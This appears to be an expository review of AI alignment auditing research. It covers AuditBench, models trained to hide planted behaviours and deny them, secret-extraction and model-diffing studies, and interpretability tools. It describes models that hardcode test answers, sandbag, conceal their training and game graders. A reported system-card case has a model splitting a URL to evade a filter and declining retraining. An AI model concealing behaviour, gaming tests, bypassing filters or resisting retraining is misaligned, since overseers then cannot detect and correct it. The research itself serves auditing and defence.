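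For the 2025 audit, researchers had trained the SAE on the model's own activations and data, an advantage that an outside auditor might lack. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues instead tried an off-the-shelf SAE on their replica. They found a feature that was active on the synthetic documents and where the model exploited an invented flaw, for example where it quoted a country's population for no reason or recommended a film. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and sometimes to text about machine learning, so its usual meaning would have given an auditor only a faint clue. The evidence is only a correlation, and the researchers say they do not know whether finding the feature would have helped a team to win.

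### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, because a single model with one hidden behaviour cannot show which tools work in general. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that respond as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third hardcodes the expected answers to pass the tests when a coding problem is impossible.

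Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 documents in which fictional evaluators discover the behaviour in PRISM-4. The document models learn from descriptions of the behaviour as well as examples of it, which affects how much they reveal. Before any training to conceal the behaviour, the transcript models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document models on about 51%.

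They then trained every model not to confess to its planted behaviour. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained models to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) used the rewritten answers as good examples and the confessions as bad ones, and it made models less likely to confess than SFT did. They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways and hid it in two ways, which gave 56 models.

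The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, a total of 896 runs per set.

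One of the 13 sets is chat alone. Three others are black-box tools that avoid the assistant persona, in which the model has learned to hide its behaviour. Prefilling writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text with no chat format. A fourth black-box tool provides summaries from Petri, an automated system that holds many probing conversations with the target in advance. The five white-box tools are an SAE, the logit lens, activation oracles (which describe activations in words) and two steering vectors, one for honesty and one derived from prefills that tend to produce confessions.

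The last three sets are scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. In these, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs for the investigator, runs them all on the target, and gives the investigator the results.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
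| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

These figures differ from those in the March 2026 announcement because the researchers later found a bug in the KTO data. In about 11% of the training pairs, the supposedly good answer was a user's message, and the resulting models sometimes invented the user's next turn. The researchers retrained those models and reran all the experiments.

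Success rates differed widely between types of model. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document models with SFT and 82.6% on document models with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript models. This is probably because the document models learned their behaviour from plain text, so asking them to continue plain text produces something like their training data. On transcript models with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

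White-box tools also did best on the easiest models. On document models with SFT, the five tools averaged 46.9% success, against 40.2% for chat alone. They changed success by less than one point on transcript models with SFT, and lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the document and transcript models with KTO. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average uplift over all 56 models was about zero. Honesty steering is much of the reason the average was so low. The other four tools averaged roughly three points above chat alone, with activation oracles and prefill steering the strongest of them.

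SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in individual cases. One document model with SFT expresses scepticism about AI regulation when someone mentions specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's list of active features included AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. Other tools worked better on this model. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

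This case also favours the tools because the model is one of the 12, out of 56, that the researchers used to set the tools' parameters, such as how strictly to filter the SAE's features. All 12 were trained with SFT, which might partly explain why the white-box tools do better on SFT models than on KTO ones.

No white-box tool helped with the model that is positive only with Anthropic researchers. Using scaffolded user sampling, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document version and 14 of 16 on the transcript version, both with SFT. When the model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then claimed to be from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism.

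### The tool-to-agent gap

Running the full investigation is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool without the investigator. In one of these tests, a language model reads all of the tool's output at once and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge is told the behaviour and decides whether each piece of output points towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

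First, agents don't use the tools enough, or don't use them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. With the plain version, the investigator succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document models' behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

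Tools can also distract the investigator from a method that was working. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give the target a chance to commit sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. Investigators that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri did help with one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which the investigator found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have and the investigator followed up these false leads.

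Finally, the investigator may see good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE listed a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hardcoding. Investigators can also misread black-box evidence. One model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on, and the Petri summaries described this plainly, but investigators took it for sycophancy.

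Part of the gap may come from the test with the informed judge, because a clue is much easier to recognise when the judge knows the answer. The competitive programming feature looks like an obvious clue in hindsight, but an investigator sees it in a long list with many irrelevant features.

### Tool, packaging or investigator?

Plain and scaffolded text completion give the investigator the same kind of access to the target, but their scores differ by about 23 points, far more than the average effect of adding white-box access. A low score for a white-box tool could therefore mean that the activations contain nothing useful, that the tool presents its output badly, or that the investigator can't interpret that output.

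Honesty steering was the worst tool in the table, but there is evidence that the problem was how it was implemented. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty vector with one built from new contrasting examples and changed how the vector was applied. On the document models, the investigator's success rate rose to about 83–91%, compared with 35–39% for the original tool and 42–44% with no steering. Scaffolded text completion does about as well on the same type of model. The test didn't include the harder transcript models, and it probably used the KTO models from before the bug fix, though the bug did not affect the SFT models.

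Success also depends on the investigator. In the 2025 game, pooling the work of many agents tripled the success rate without any new tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve, since a better agent could write its own varied inputs. But in a November 2026 review of the field, Barez and colleagues still consider making mechanistic tools give agents a clear advantage an open challenge.

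A larger experiment with a different agent also produced mixed results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients or aggressive treatment for young ones. They scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. All three of their white-box tools (honesty steering, SAE features and a relative of the logit lens) helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the average score on the age bias by 0.21. Auditing without white-box tools worked best on models that stated the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79), so interpretability tools have less to add for those models.

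AuditBench's score doesn't measure false alarms, because the investigator gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones and every model in the set has a hidden behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game in which only some models were deliberately underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models.

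A method can do well on AuditBench without explaining anything about a model's internals. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours. Attaching these weights to a new model makes it describe its own behaviour. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best white-box one. (These figures appear to predate the corrected models, so the 59% is not comparable with the 58.0% above.) On the replica of the 2025 model, the model described 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. But its output never mentioned the underlying aim of pleasing reward models, so a game that asked for that aim would show no gain from the adapter.

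### Extracting a secret

Researchers can reduce the investigator's influence by giving it a simpler job. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a particular fact while denying they know it. They then gave a small language model one exchange with the target, along with a tool's output, and asked it to guess the secret. The small model was told what kind of secret to look for, so it did not have to plan an investigation or form a hypothesis from scratch.

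The models had three kinds of secret. The first kind of model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows an instruction hidden in an encoded string, for example to reply in Polish. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) while claiming not to know the user's gender.

On ordinary prompts, both the logit lens and SAEs raised the guesser's success in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues also ran a control that AuditBench lacks, giving the guesser the same kind of white-box output from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This output did not help, except slightly in the encoded-instruction setting, where the original model could already decode some of the string. The useful information therefore came from what the models had learned in training, not from the guesser's ability to infer a secret from any list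 of words. Logit lens tokens generally helped more than written descriptions of SAE features, which tended to be too broad to identify one specific word.

When a user asked for the secret directly, the best tools were black-box. Prefilling the reply with words like "My secret is:", or having the model write the user's side of the conversation, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools beat the baseline in both settings but did less well than the black-box ones. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activations may not contain it at that moment. If they don't, even a completely accurate tool would find nothing. Almost every method failed on the secret word when users asked for it directly, though prefilling did better if the prompt asked for the word in another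 language, because training had mainly suppressed the English word.

Two differences may explain why plain prefilling worked here but did nothing for AuditBench's investigator. Cywiński and colleagues chose effective prefills on a separate set of prompts, whereas AuditBench's investigator had to think of its own. AuditBench's researchers also used prefills to interrogate their models while training them not to confess, which taught the models to resist prefills. Changes to training can also favour white-box tools. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues did not mix unrelated conversations into the training data for two of the three settings, which made white-box tools unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

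### Comparing two models

An auditor who has both the suspect model and an earlier version of it can look for differences between them, which researchers call model diffing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares an SAE method with a simple one that uses only language models. Both start from the two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers group similar differences and have a language model summarise each group. The SAE method runs the answers through a third model and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. This method doesn't use the activations of the two models being compared, so the experiment tests SAEs as a way of analysing text and provides little evidence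 about the value of looking inside a model.

Both methods produce statements such as "model A uses more tables". Kempf and colleagues scored them on 500 new prompts:

frequency = pairs of answers where the behaviour appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the statement names the right model / pairs where the behaviour appears

The simple method and the SAE method scored about the same on both measures. In one test, both detected that one of the models had learned to give risky financial advice. The statement about this advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, so an auditor who ranked differences by frequency could easily have missed the most important one. Only the simple method reported that this model's answers had become much shorter (68 tokens on average, down from 496). In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method reported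 that one version used more tables, while the SAE method reported that it used more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table.

Both methods failed on the model from Cywiński and colleagues' experiment that assumes its user is a woman. They detected only that its answers were shorter and sometimes broken, which was true but a side effect of the training. The model never stated its assumption in its answers, so a text-based method had little to find. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it. The logit lens and SAEs helped reveal this secret in the earlier experiment, but the guesser there only had to choose between two answers about the user's gender.

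## Do results from planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arose on their own?

An auditor can also apply model diffing to activations instead of answers. This works so well on model organisms that researchers have begun to doubt whether these models are a fair test. The planted behaviour usually comes from narrow fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on data about a single subject. If this leaves traces that ordinary training does not, a tool could succeed in auditing games by detecting those traces and still be useless on a model whose bad behaviour arose by accident.

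### Marks left by narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, for example about money or medicine, and six gave hints about a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

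The researchers ran each organism and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. They subtracted the original model's activations at a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the result separately for each of the first five tokens:

difference at position *j* = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation at *j* − original activation at *j*)

These averages revealed the subject of the training, even though the first few words of a random web page have nothing to do with cakes or cats. The researchers translated each difference into words with a method called Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt and records which words the model then predicts. At the most revealing position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data. Steering with the difference also revealed the subject. When asked for a joke about a barista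 and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had learned false facts about baking started to write instructions for making a cake.

An agent running on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that saw only the models' ordinary answers did so for 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. On details, such as the particular false facts, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the organisms, and the second for 1%.

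Minder and colleagues think the marks are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents slightly better by favouring baking whatever it is reading. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents, so the bias had been helping there. Two of the three models they tested also became better at predicting ordinary text. The third became slightly worse, but replacements along unrelated directions made it worse by about as much.

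Broad training does not seem to have this effect. The same method found little or no trace of the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared fine-tuned models with the raw versions from before chat training, so the narrow training stood out even among the changes made by chat training. A real model's behaviours come from large and varied datasets, which probably leave much weaker signals.

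One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Adding 4,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 about false facts made the marks much fainter, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, so it is unclear whether mixing hid the behaviour or only weakened it.

### The same behaviour, planted in seven ways

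To separate those two effects, researchers need organisms that show a behaviour equally strongly after different kinds of training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 of them from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, two small models with about a billion parameters each. They chose three harmless behaviours. One set of models treats eight false claims about cakes as true, such as that the butter should be frozen. Another favours Italian food, and the third mentions submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters.

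The researchers planted each behaviour in seven ways. Six of these came from three training methods, each used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. AuditBench also uses two of the methods, imitating transcripts and learning from synthetic documents. The third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), gives a model two answers to the same prompt and trains it to favour one.

The seventh method, which the researchers call integrated training, is more realistic. OLMo's training data is public, so they could repeat the original DPO stage, which used 378,301 pairs of answers, with the behaviour worked into less than 2.5% of the data. A real model could pick up an unwanted behaviour in much the same way, from an unnoticed pattern in a small part of a large dataset.

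They then adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the versions of each behaviour were about equally strong. The false cake facts appeared in roughly 30% of answers to relevant prompts, the preference for Italian food in about 12%, and submarines in about 77%. Nearly every version was within six percentage points of the integrated one. The behaviours almost never appeared on unrelated prompts. An investigator reading only ordinary answers could seldom work out what a model had learned, and the main results exclude the submarine models for which this was not true.

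Four tools were then used to try to reveal the behaviours: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a newer relative of the logit lens that corrects for the way representations change between layers. All four were applied to differences between the altered model's activations and those of a reference model. The table gives the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models. Its last two columns show the total probability of behaviour-related words among the lens's top 100 words.

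| Training method | Relevant answers with submarines | Logit lens, second-last layer | Logit lens, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

All five models talk about submarines at roughly the same rate, but their scores at the last layer differ by a factor of 20. The model that is easiest to read at that layer is the hardest to read one layer earlier. A researcher who tested the logit lens only at the last layer of the last model in the table would think it was an excellent auditing tool.

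The other tools' scores also varied widely, and the ranking of training methods changed from one behaviour to another and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The most consistent result was that integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest score for activation oracles and steering in practically every comparison. Chance in training probably explains little of the variation, because the scores barely changed when the researchers retrained the OLMo cake models with the data in a different order. But when they wrote new training data for the submarine behaviour, the resulting models were consistently harder for the tools to read.

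Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the planted behaviours. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' results. The conflict may be partly because they kept the number of relevant documents fixed, so their mixed models sometimes learned less. Szablewski and colleagues instead kept the strength of the behaviour fixed, which can take more training. With DPO, for example, their mixed cake model saw about 6,750 examples of the behaviour, while the unmixed one saw 2,688. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the marks Minder and colleagues studied also faded in models that still learned the false facts fairly well.

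Distillation hid behaviours much better. In this method, a model that already has the behaviour answers a set of prompts, and a clean model from the other family learns to imitate the answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones, although the researchers had again tried to match its strength. When the first model had learned through DPO, the figure for the distilled model was only 5.6%. The researchers suggest that artificial training data has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in the model. A distilled model never sees that data, because it learns only from another model's normal writing.

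Even the good scores depended on having a reference model. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the last submarine model in the table without subtracting the reference activations, the probability on relevant words at the last layer fell from 0.687 to about 0.00001. Developers keep earlier versions of their models, but two versions of a commercial model differ in many ways, and an auditor would have to work out which differences matter.

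These are very small models with harmless habits, and even integrated training plants a behaviour on purpose. The experiment therefore cannot show how a tool would score on a behaviour that arose naturally, but it does show that a score on one organism, or on several trained the same way, is a poor basis for guessing. AuditBench used more than one training method but did not match the strength of the behaviours, so some of the differences between its types of model may come from strength rather than from how readable the models are.

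### Behaviours found in ordinary conversations

A more direct approach is to test tools on behaviours that nobody planted. But nobody knows the true causes of these behaviours, so there is no answer to check a tool against. A good explanation of a behaviour should still help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes, a standard that researchers call counterfactual simulatability. Karvonen and colleagues test explanations this way by experimenting on the prompt, and in August 2026 they published CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that runs such experiments automatically.

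CHIVE starts by collecting 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out surprising behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. Its randomNum function, with parameters named "max" and "min", multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

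Next, an investigating agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It typically does this 10 to 15 times for each behaviour, and another model checks whether the experiments support its conclusion. The names of the script's two parameters evidently caused Gemma's mistakes, because replacing them with "a" and "b" reduced the mistakes to 1 in 30 responses. Removing the rest of the script made almost no difference. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters do helped only a little, and Gemma was still wrong 73% of the time.

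Each chosen experiment then becomes a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. CHIVE labels the claim true if the rate moved by 50 points or more and false if it moved by 15 or less, and discards anything in between. The claim about renaming the parameters is true, because the rate moved by 83 points. CHIVE leaves a gap between the thresholds because 30 responses give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the real rate is 50% both before and after an edit, the measured change will have a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator had thought each of them worth testing.

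The researchers removed claims that were vague, hard to reproduce or about several changes at once, which left 1,294 for Gemma, slightly more than half of them true. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and one claim at a time, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. They then repeated the test, letting Opus call an interpretability tool up to five times per claim. The tools were activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. The table gives the AUC for Opus and for two other models given the same test.

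| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| + activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| + natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| + sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues looked for a version of the test in which the tools would help, but found none. They changed the number of calls and the number of tokens the tools could read, and they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions. They also repeated the test on a second target model, on that model with written reasoning switched on, and on the full set of claims without the quality filters.

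### Why the tools did not help

The tools' output reversed Opus's verdict on 8–16% of the claims, depending on the tool, but the corrections and the new mistakes roughly cancelled out. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus more often judged that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but rarely described the first as causing the second. The researchers found explicit statements of cause in the natural language autoencoder's output for three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Opus's choice of tokens did not explain this low figure, since reading every token in the conversation raised it only to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But Opus could already find most of that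 information in the conversation, and adding the hints to its predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001.

In one conversation, a user asked what sort of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". The user had not mentioned that channel. The name appeared only as a default setting for a different tool in the prompt, and Gemma had copied it from there. With only the conversation, Opus rated this explanation slightly more likely than not. The channel belongs to a famous streamer, and when Opus was also given the autoencoder's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it switched to the wrong answer.

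The tools do sometimes help. Gemma misread a fragment of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. Opus at first thought the surrounding code had caused the mistake. But the autoencoder's descriptions repeated the same phrase about optimisation at every token and never mentioned the surrounding code, so Opus correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association between the fragment and the trick.

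Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier because they add something to the activations that doesn't fit the context. If a model has a secret word, the word may be active when nothing in the conversation refers to it, and an investigator only has to notice it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually a phrase already in the prompt. A tool that outputs this phrase gives the investigator no new information, and it seldom identifies the phrase as the cause.

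This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. An investigator in an auditing game has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the predictor here already knows the behaviour and has to predict the effect of an edit. Predicting the effect might be hard for these tools even with planted behaviours. Running the same prediction test on model organisms would show whether it is.

Even if the tools are meant for suggesting explanations, which people then test in other ways, they are not much help when someone has already noticed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described each behaviour, but not the cause, to two older Claude models. Both models included the right explanation in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tools may be more useful for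 searching thousands of conversations for behaviours that nobody has noticed yet, which CHIVE does not test.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They allowed the tools to read activations but not to change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. This excludes steering and activation patching, which provide the best evidence about causes. They also don't know the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. There seems to be some room for improvement, because two Qwen models trained to predict their own behaviour beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033 on the unfiltered claims. The Qwen models probably didn't do better by observing their own workings, since a different model trained on the same data about the smaller Qwen model predicted that model's behaviour just as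 well.

The test is also a proxy. Anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment, so predicting its result has no practical value. Karvonen and colleagues want to know whether tools can be trusted on questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They think failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones. But every behaviour in their data has a cause that someone can remove by editing the prompt, and reading the conversation carefully may work best in such cases.

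### How Anthropic uses the tools when nobody knows the answer

Developers already use interpretability tools on the harder questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a long section on the model's internals. During most of the later stages of training, Anthropic ran probes for problems such as dishonesty and cheating on every transcript. Claude sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and staff read the most worrying ones. An investigating agent then examined concerning transcripts with a natural language autoencoder to find places where the activations did not match the model's stated reasoning.

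Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can hallucinate. A description alone shows only that the model associates its situation with some concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. Anthropic heeds this warning in some cases. In one, a tester wrote harmful text as the start of the model's reply. The model continued briefly, then refused to go on. Its reply did not mention a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly did. Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the test, but that this example doesn't show whether it refused for that reason.

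In another case, a simulated user asked the model to consent to a kind of retraining. The model calmly declined and promised not to sabotage anything, while the autoencoder described it as "weighing sabotage". Anthropic points out that the whole conversation was about the model's autonomy, so the autoencoder might produce such phrases even if the model had no such thoughts. Anthropic still takes them as a sign of some gap between the model's internal reaction and its reply.

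The wording elsewhere is less cautious. The model was asked to search a collection of papers exhaustively but gave up after one search. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. The main text says this "suggests" a mistaken association, but a caption says the descriptions indicate that the model "believed the budget was nearly exhausted". It is a much stronger claim that a belief made the model stop. An experiment like CHIVE's could test that claim by changing the number on the token counter and measuring how often the model gives up.

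The cases also differ in how much the tool adds to the transcript. When a filter blocked a web address, the model split the address into pieces to get past it, and the autoencoder described a "trick to bypass URL filter", which anyone could have guessed from reading the command. The remark about tokens is more informative if it is true, because nothing in the transcript suggests it, but that also means the transcript doesn't support it.

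Anthropic has better evidence about what it calls grader awareness, meaning that the model represents that something will grade its work. Nobody planted this, and it increased during training, mainly in coding tasks where the company saw a high risk that the model would exploit an AI grader. The model almost never mentioned it. The researchers used the autoencoder to measure grader awareness on 50 tokens from each transcript, then checked the results against directions computed from contrasting prompts. The two methods broadly agreed. Sparse autoencoders, however, could not detect grader awareness, either because they lacked suitable features or because the researchers could not identify them.

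The researchers then steered the model away from grader awareness. It became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, to advertise its own good conduct, and to announce that it was following instructions. Its reward in training also fell. This is causal evidence of a kind that CHIVE's rules would not have allowed. But the effects were mostly on style, and grader awareness was not the only cause of these habits. Rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use also reduced them, but lowered measured grader awareness only modestly. The company also ran these tests on a version of the model that differed from the final one in important ways.

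Anthropic compared three measures of evaluation awareness: probes, the autoencoder's descriptions, and asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three indicated high rates in the company's automated audits, but they were only weakly correlated and often disagreed about individual transcripts. Anthropic says the measures may capture different aspects of evaluation awareness, or may be noisy or flawed. It is still fairly confident that it can test the model for major alignment problems, partly because steering against evaluation awareness had only a limited effect on the model's behaviour. It also relies on evidence from outside interpretability, including realistic test scenarios based on its own use of Claude and the record of earlier models, which have mostly behaved after release as the tests predicted.

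## Where have the two criteria ranked the same methods differently?

Most results so far come from separate experiments. One team tests a tool's faithfulness on one model, and another team gives a different version of the tool to an auditor working on another model. If the tool does well in one experiment and badly in the other, the cause could be the model, the version of the tool or the person using it. To show that the two criteria rank methods differently, a study has to apply at least two methods to the same model and score each one on both faithfulness and a practical task.

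Few studies fully meet this standard. Comparisons of sparse autoencoders come closest, but they mostly measure faithfulness to the model's activations rather than to its computation. Some older studies rank layers or images instead of methods, or use a score that only resembles faithfulness. The weakest evidence comes from comparing different models or studies.

### Equal error, different contents

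Reconstruction error is a single total, so it cannot show which parts of an activation the error affects. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two reconstructions can have the same error and the same sparsity and still differ in what a probe can read from them. The proof concerns probes fitted with a penalty on large weights, a common precaution against overfitting. Deshpande fits one probe to the original activations and another to the reconstruction, then compares their predictions:

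distortion = sum over inputs of (prediction from original − prediction from reconstruction)²

The paper's example has two inputs, each with an activation made up of two numbers. Its figures are consistent with activations of (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second. Reconstruction A changes the first activation to (1.5, 0), and reconstruction B changes the second to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one active feature per input. The table gives the probe's prediction for an input that has the property, for which the correct answer is 1.

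| Property to detect | Original | Reconstruction A | Reconstruction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that only the first input has | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| One that only the second input has | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

A distorts the first property by 0.037 and the second not at all, and B does the reverse. Their average distortion is also equal, so all three overall scores are the same for both.

The example proves that probe predictions can differ, but not that they get worse. A prediction of 0.69 is closer to the correct answer than 0.50, and a probe without the penalty would read both properties perfectly from either reconstruction. The practical worry is that a reconstruction might drop a faint signal altogether. Dropping a direction increases reconstruction error in proportion to the direction's variance, whereas the distortion levels off once a probe can read the direction easily. With the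 penalty used in the example, dropping a direction of squared size 100 adds 100 to the error and 0.98 to the distortion, while dropping one of squared size 1 adds 1 to the error and 0.25 to the distortion. The first direction is therefore 100 times as important for reconstruction but only about four times as important for probes in general. For a task that depends on the fainter direction, that direction could easily be the more important one.

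Deshpande also trained three pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2 small. In each pair, one was trained as usual and the other was also trained to keep distortion low. On new data, the second kind had 10.6–11.4% less distortion and no higher reconstruction error. But GPT-2 small did worse at indirect object identification when it ran on the second kind's reconstructions. This is a small example of the two criteria disagreeing, because the autoencoder that is better for training probes is worse at preserving one of the model's behaviours. The benefit for probes may be narrow, since probes limited to a few features did not improve in a pair trained on a Pythia model.

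### Matryoshka autoencoders

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and gave them eight kinds of test. The design that stood out was the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary autoencoder has to rebuild each activation from its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka autoencoder also has to rebuild it from only the first part of the dictionary, and then from successively larger parts:

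reconstruction loss = error with the first *m*₁ features + error with the first *m*₂ features + … + error with all features

This training pushes general concepts towards the front of the dictionary.

On Gemma-2-2B, with fewer than 100 features active at once, the Matryoshka design came fifth of the seven on reconstruction. But over most of the usual range of sparsity, it did best on five of the eight tests. One of the five checks whether a single feature identifies a concept, and another is causal editing (the test that moves Paris to Japan). Two more tests delete features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR), based on SHIFT, checks whether deleting a few features removes a classifier's bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether deleting the features for one profession leaves the detection of other professions intact.

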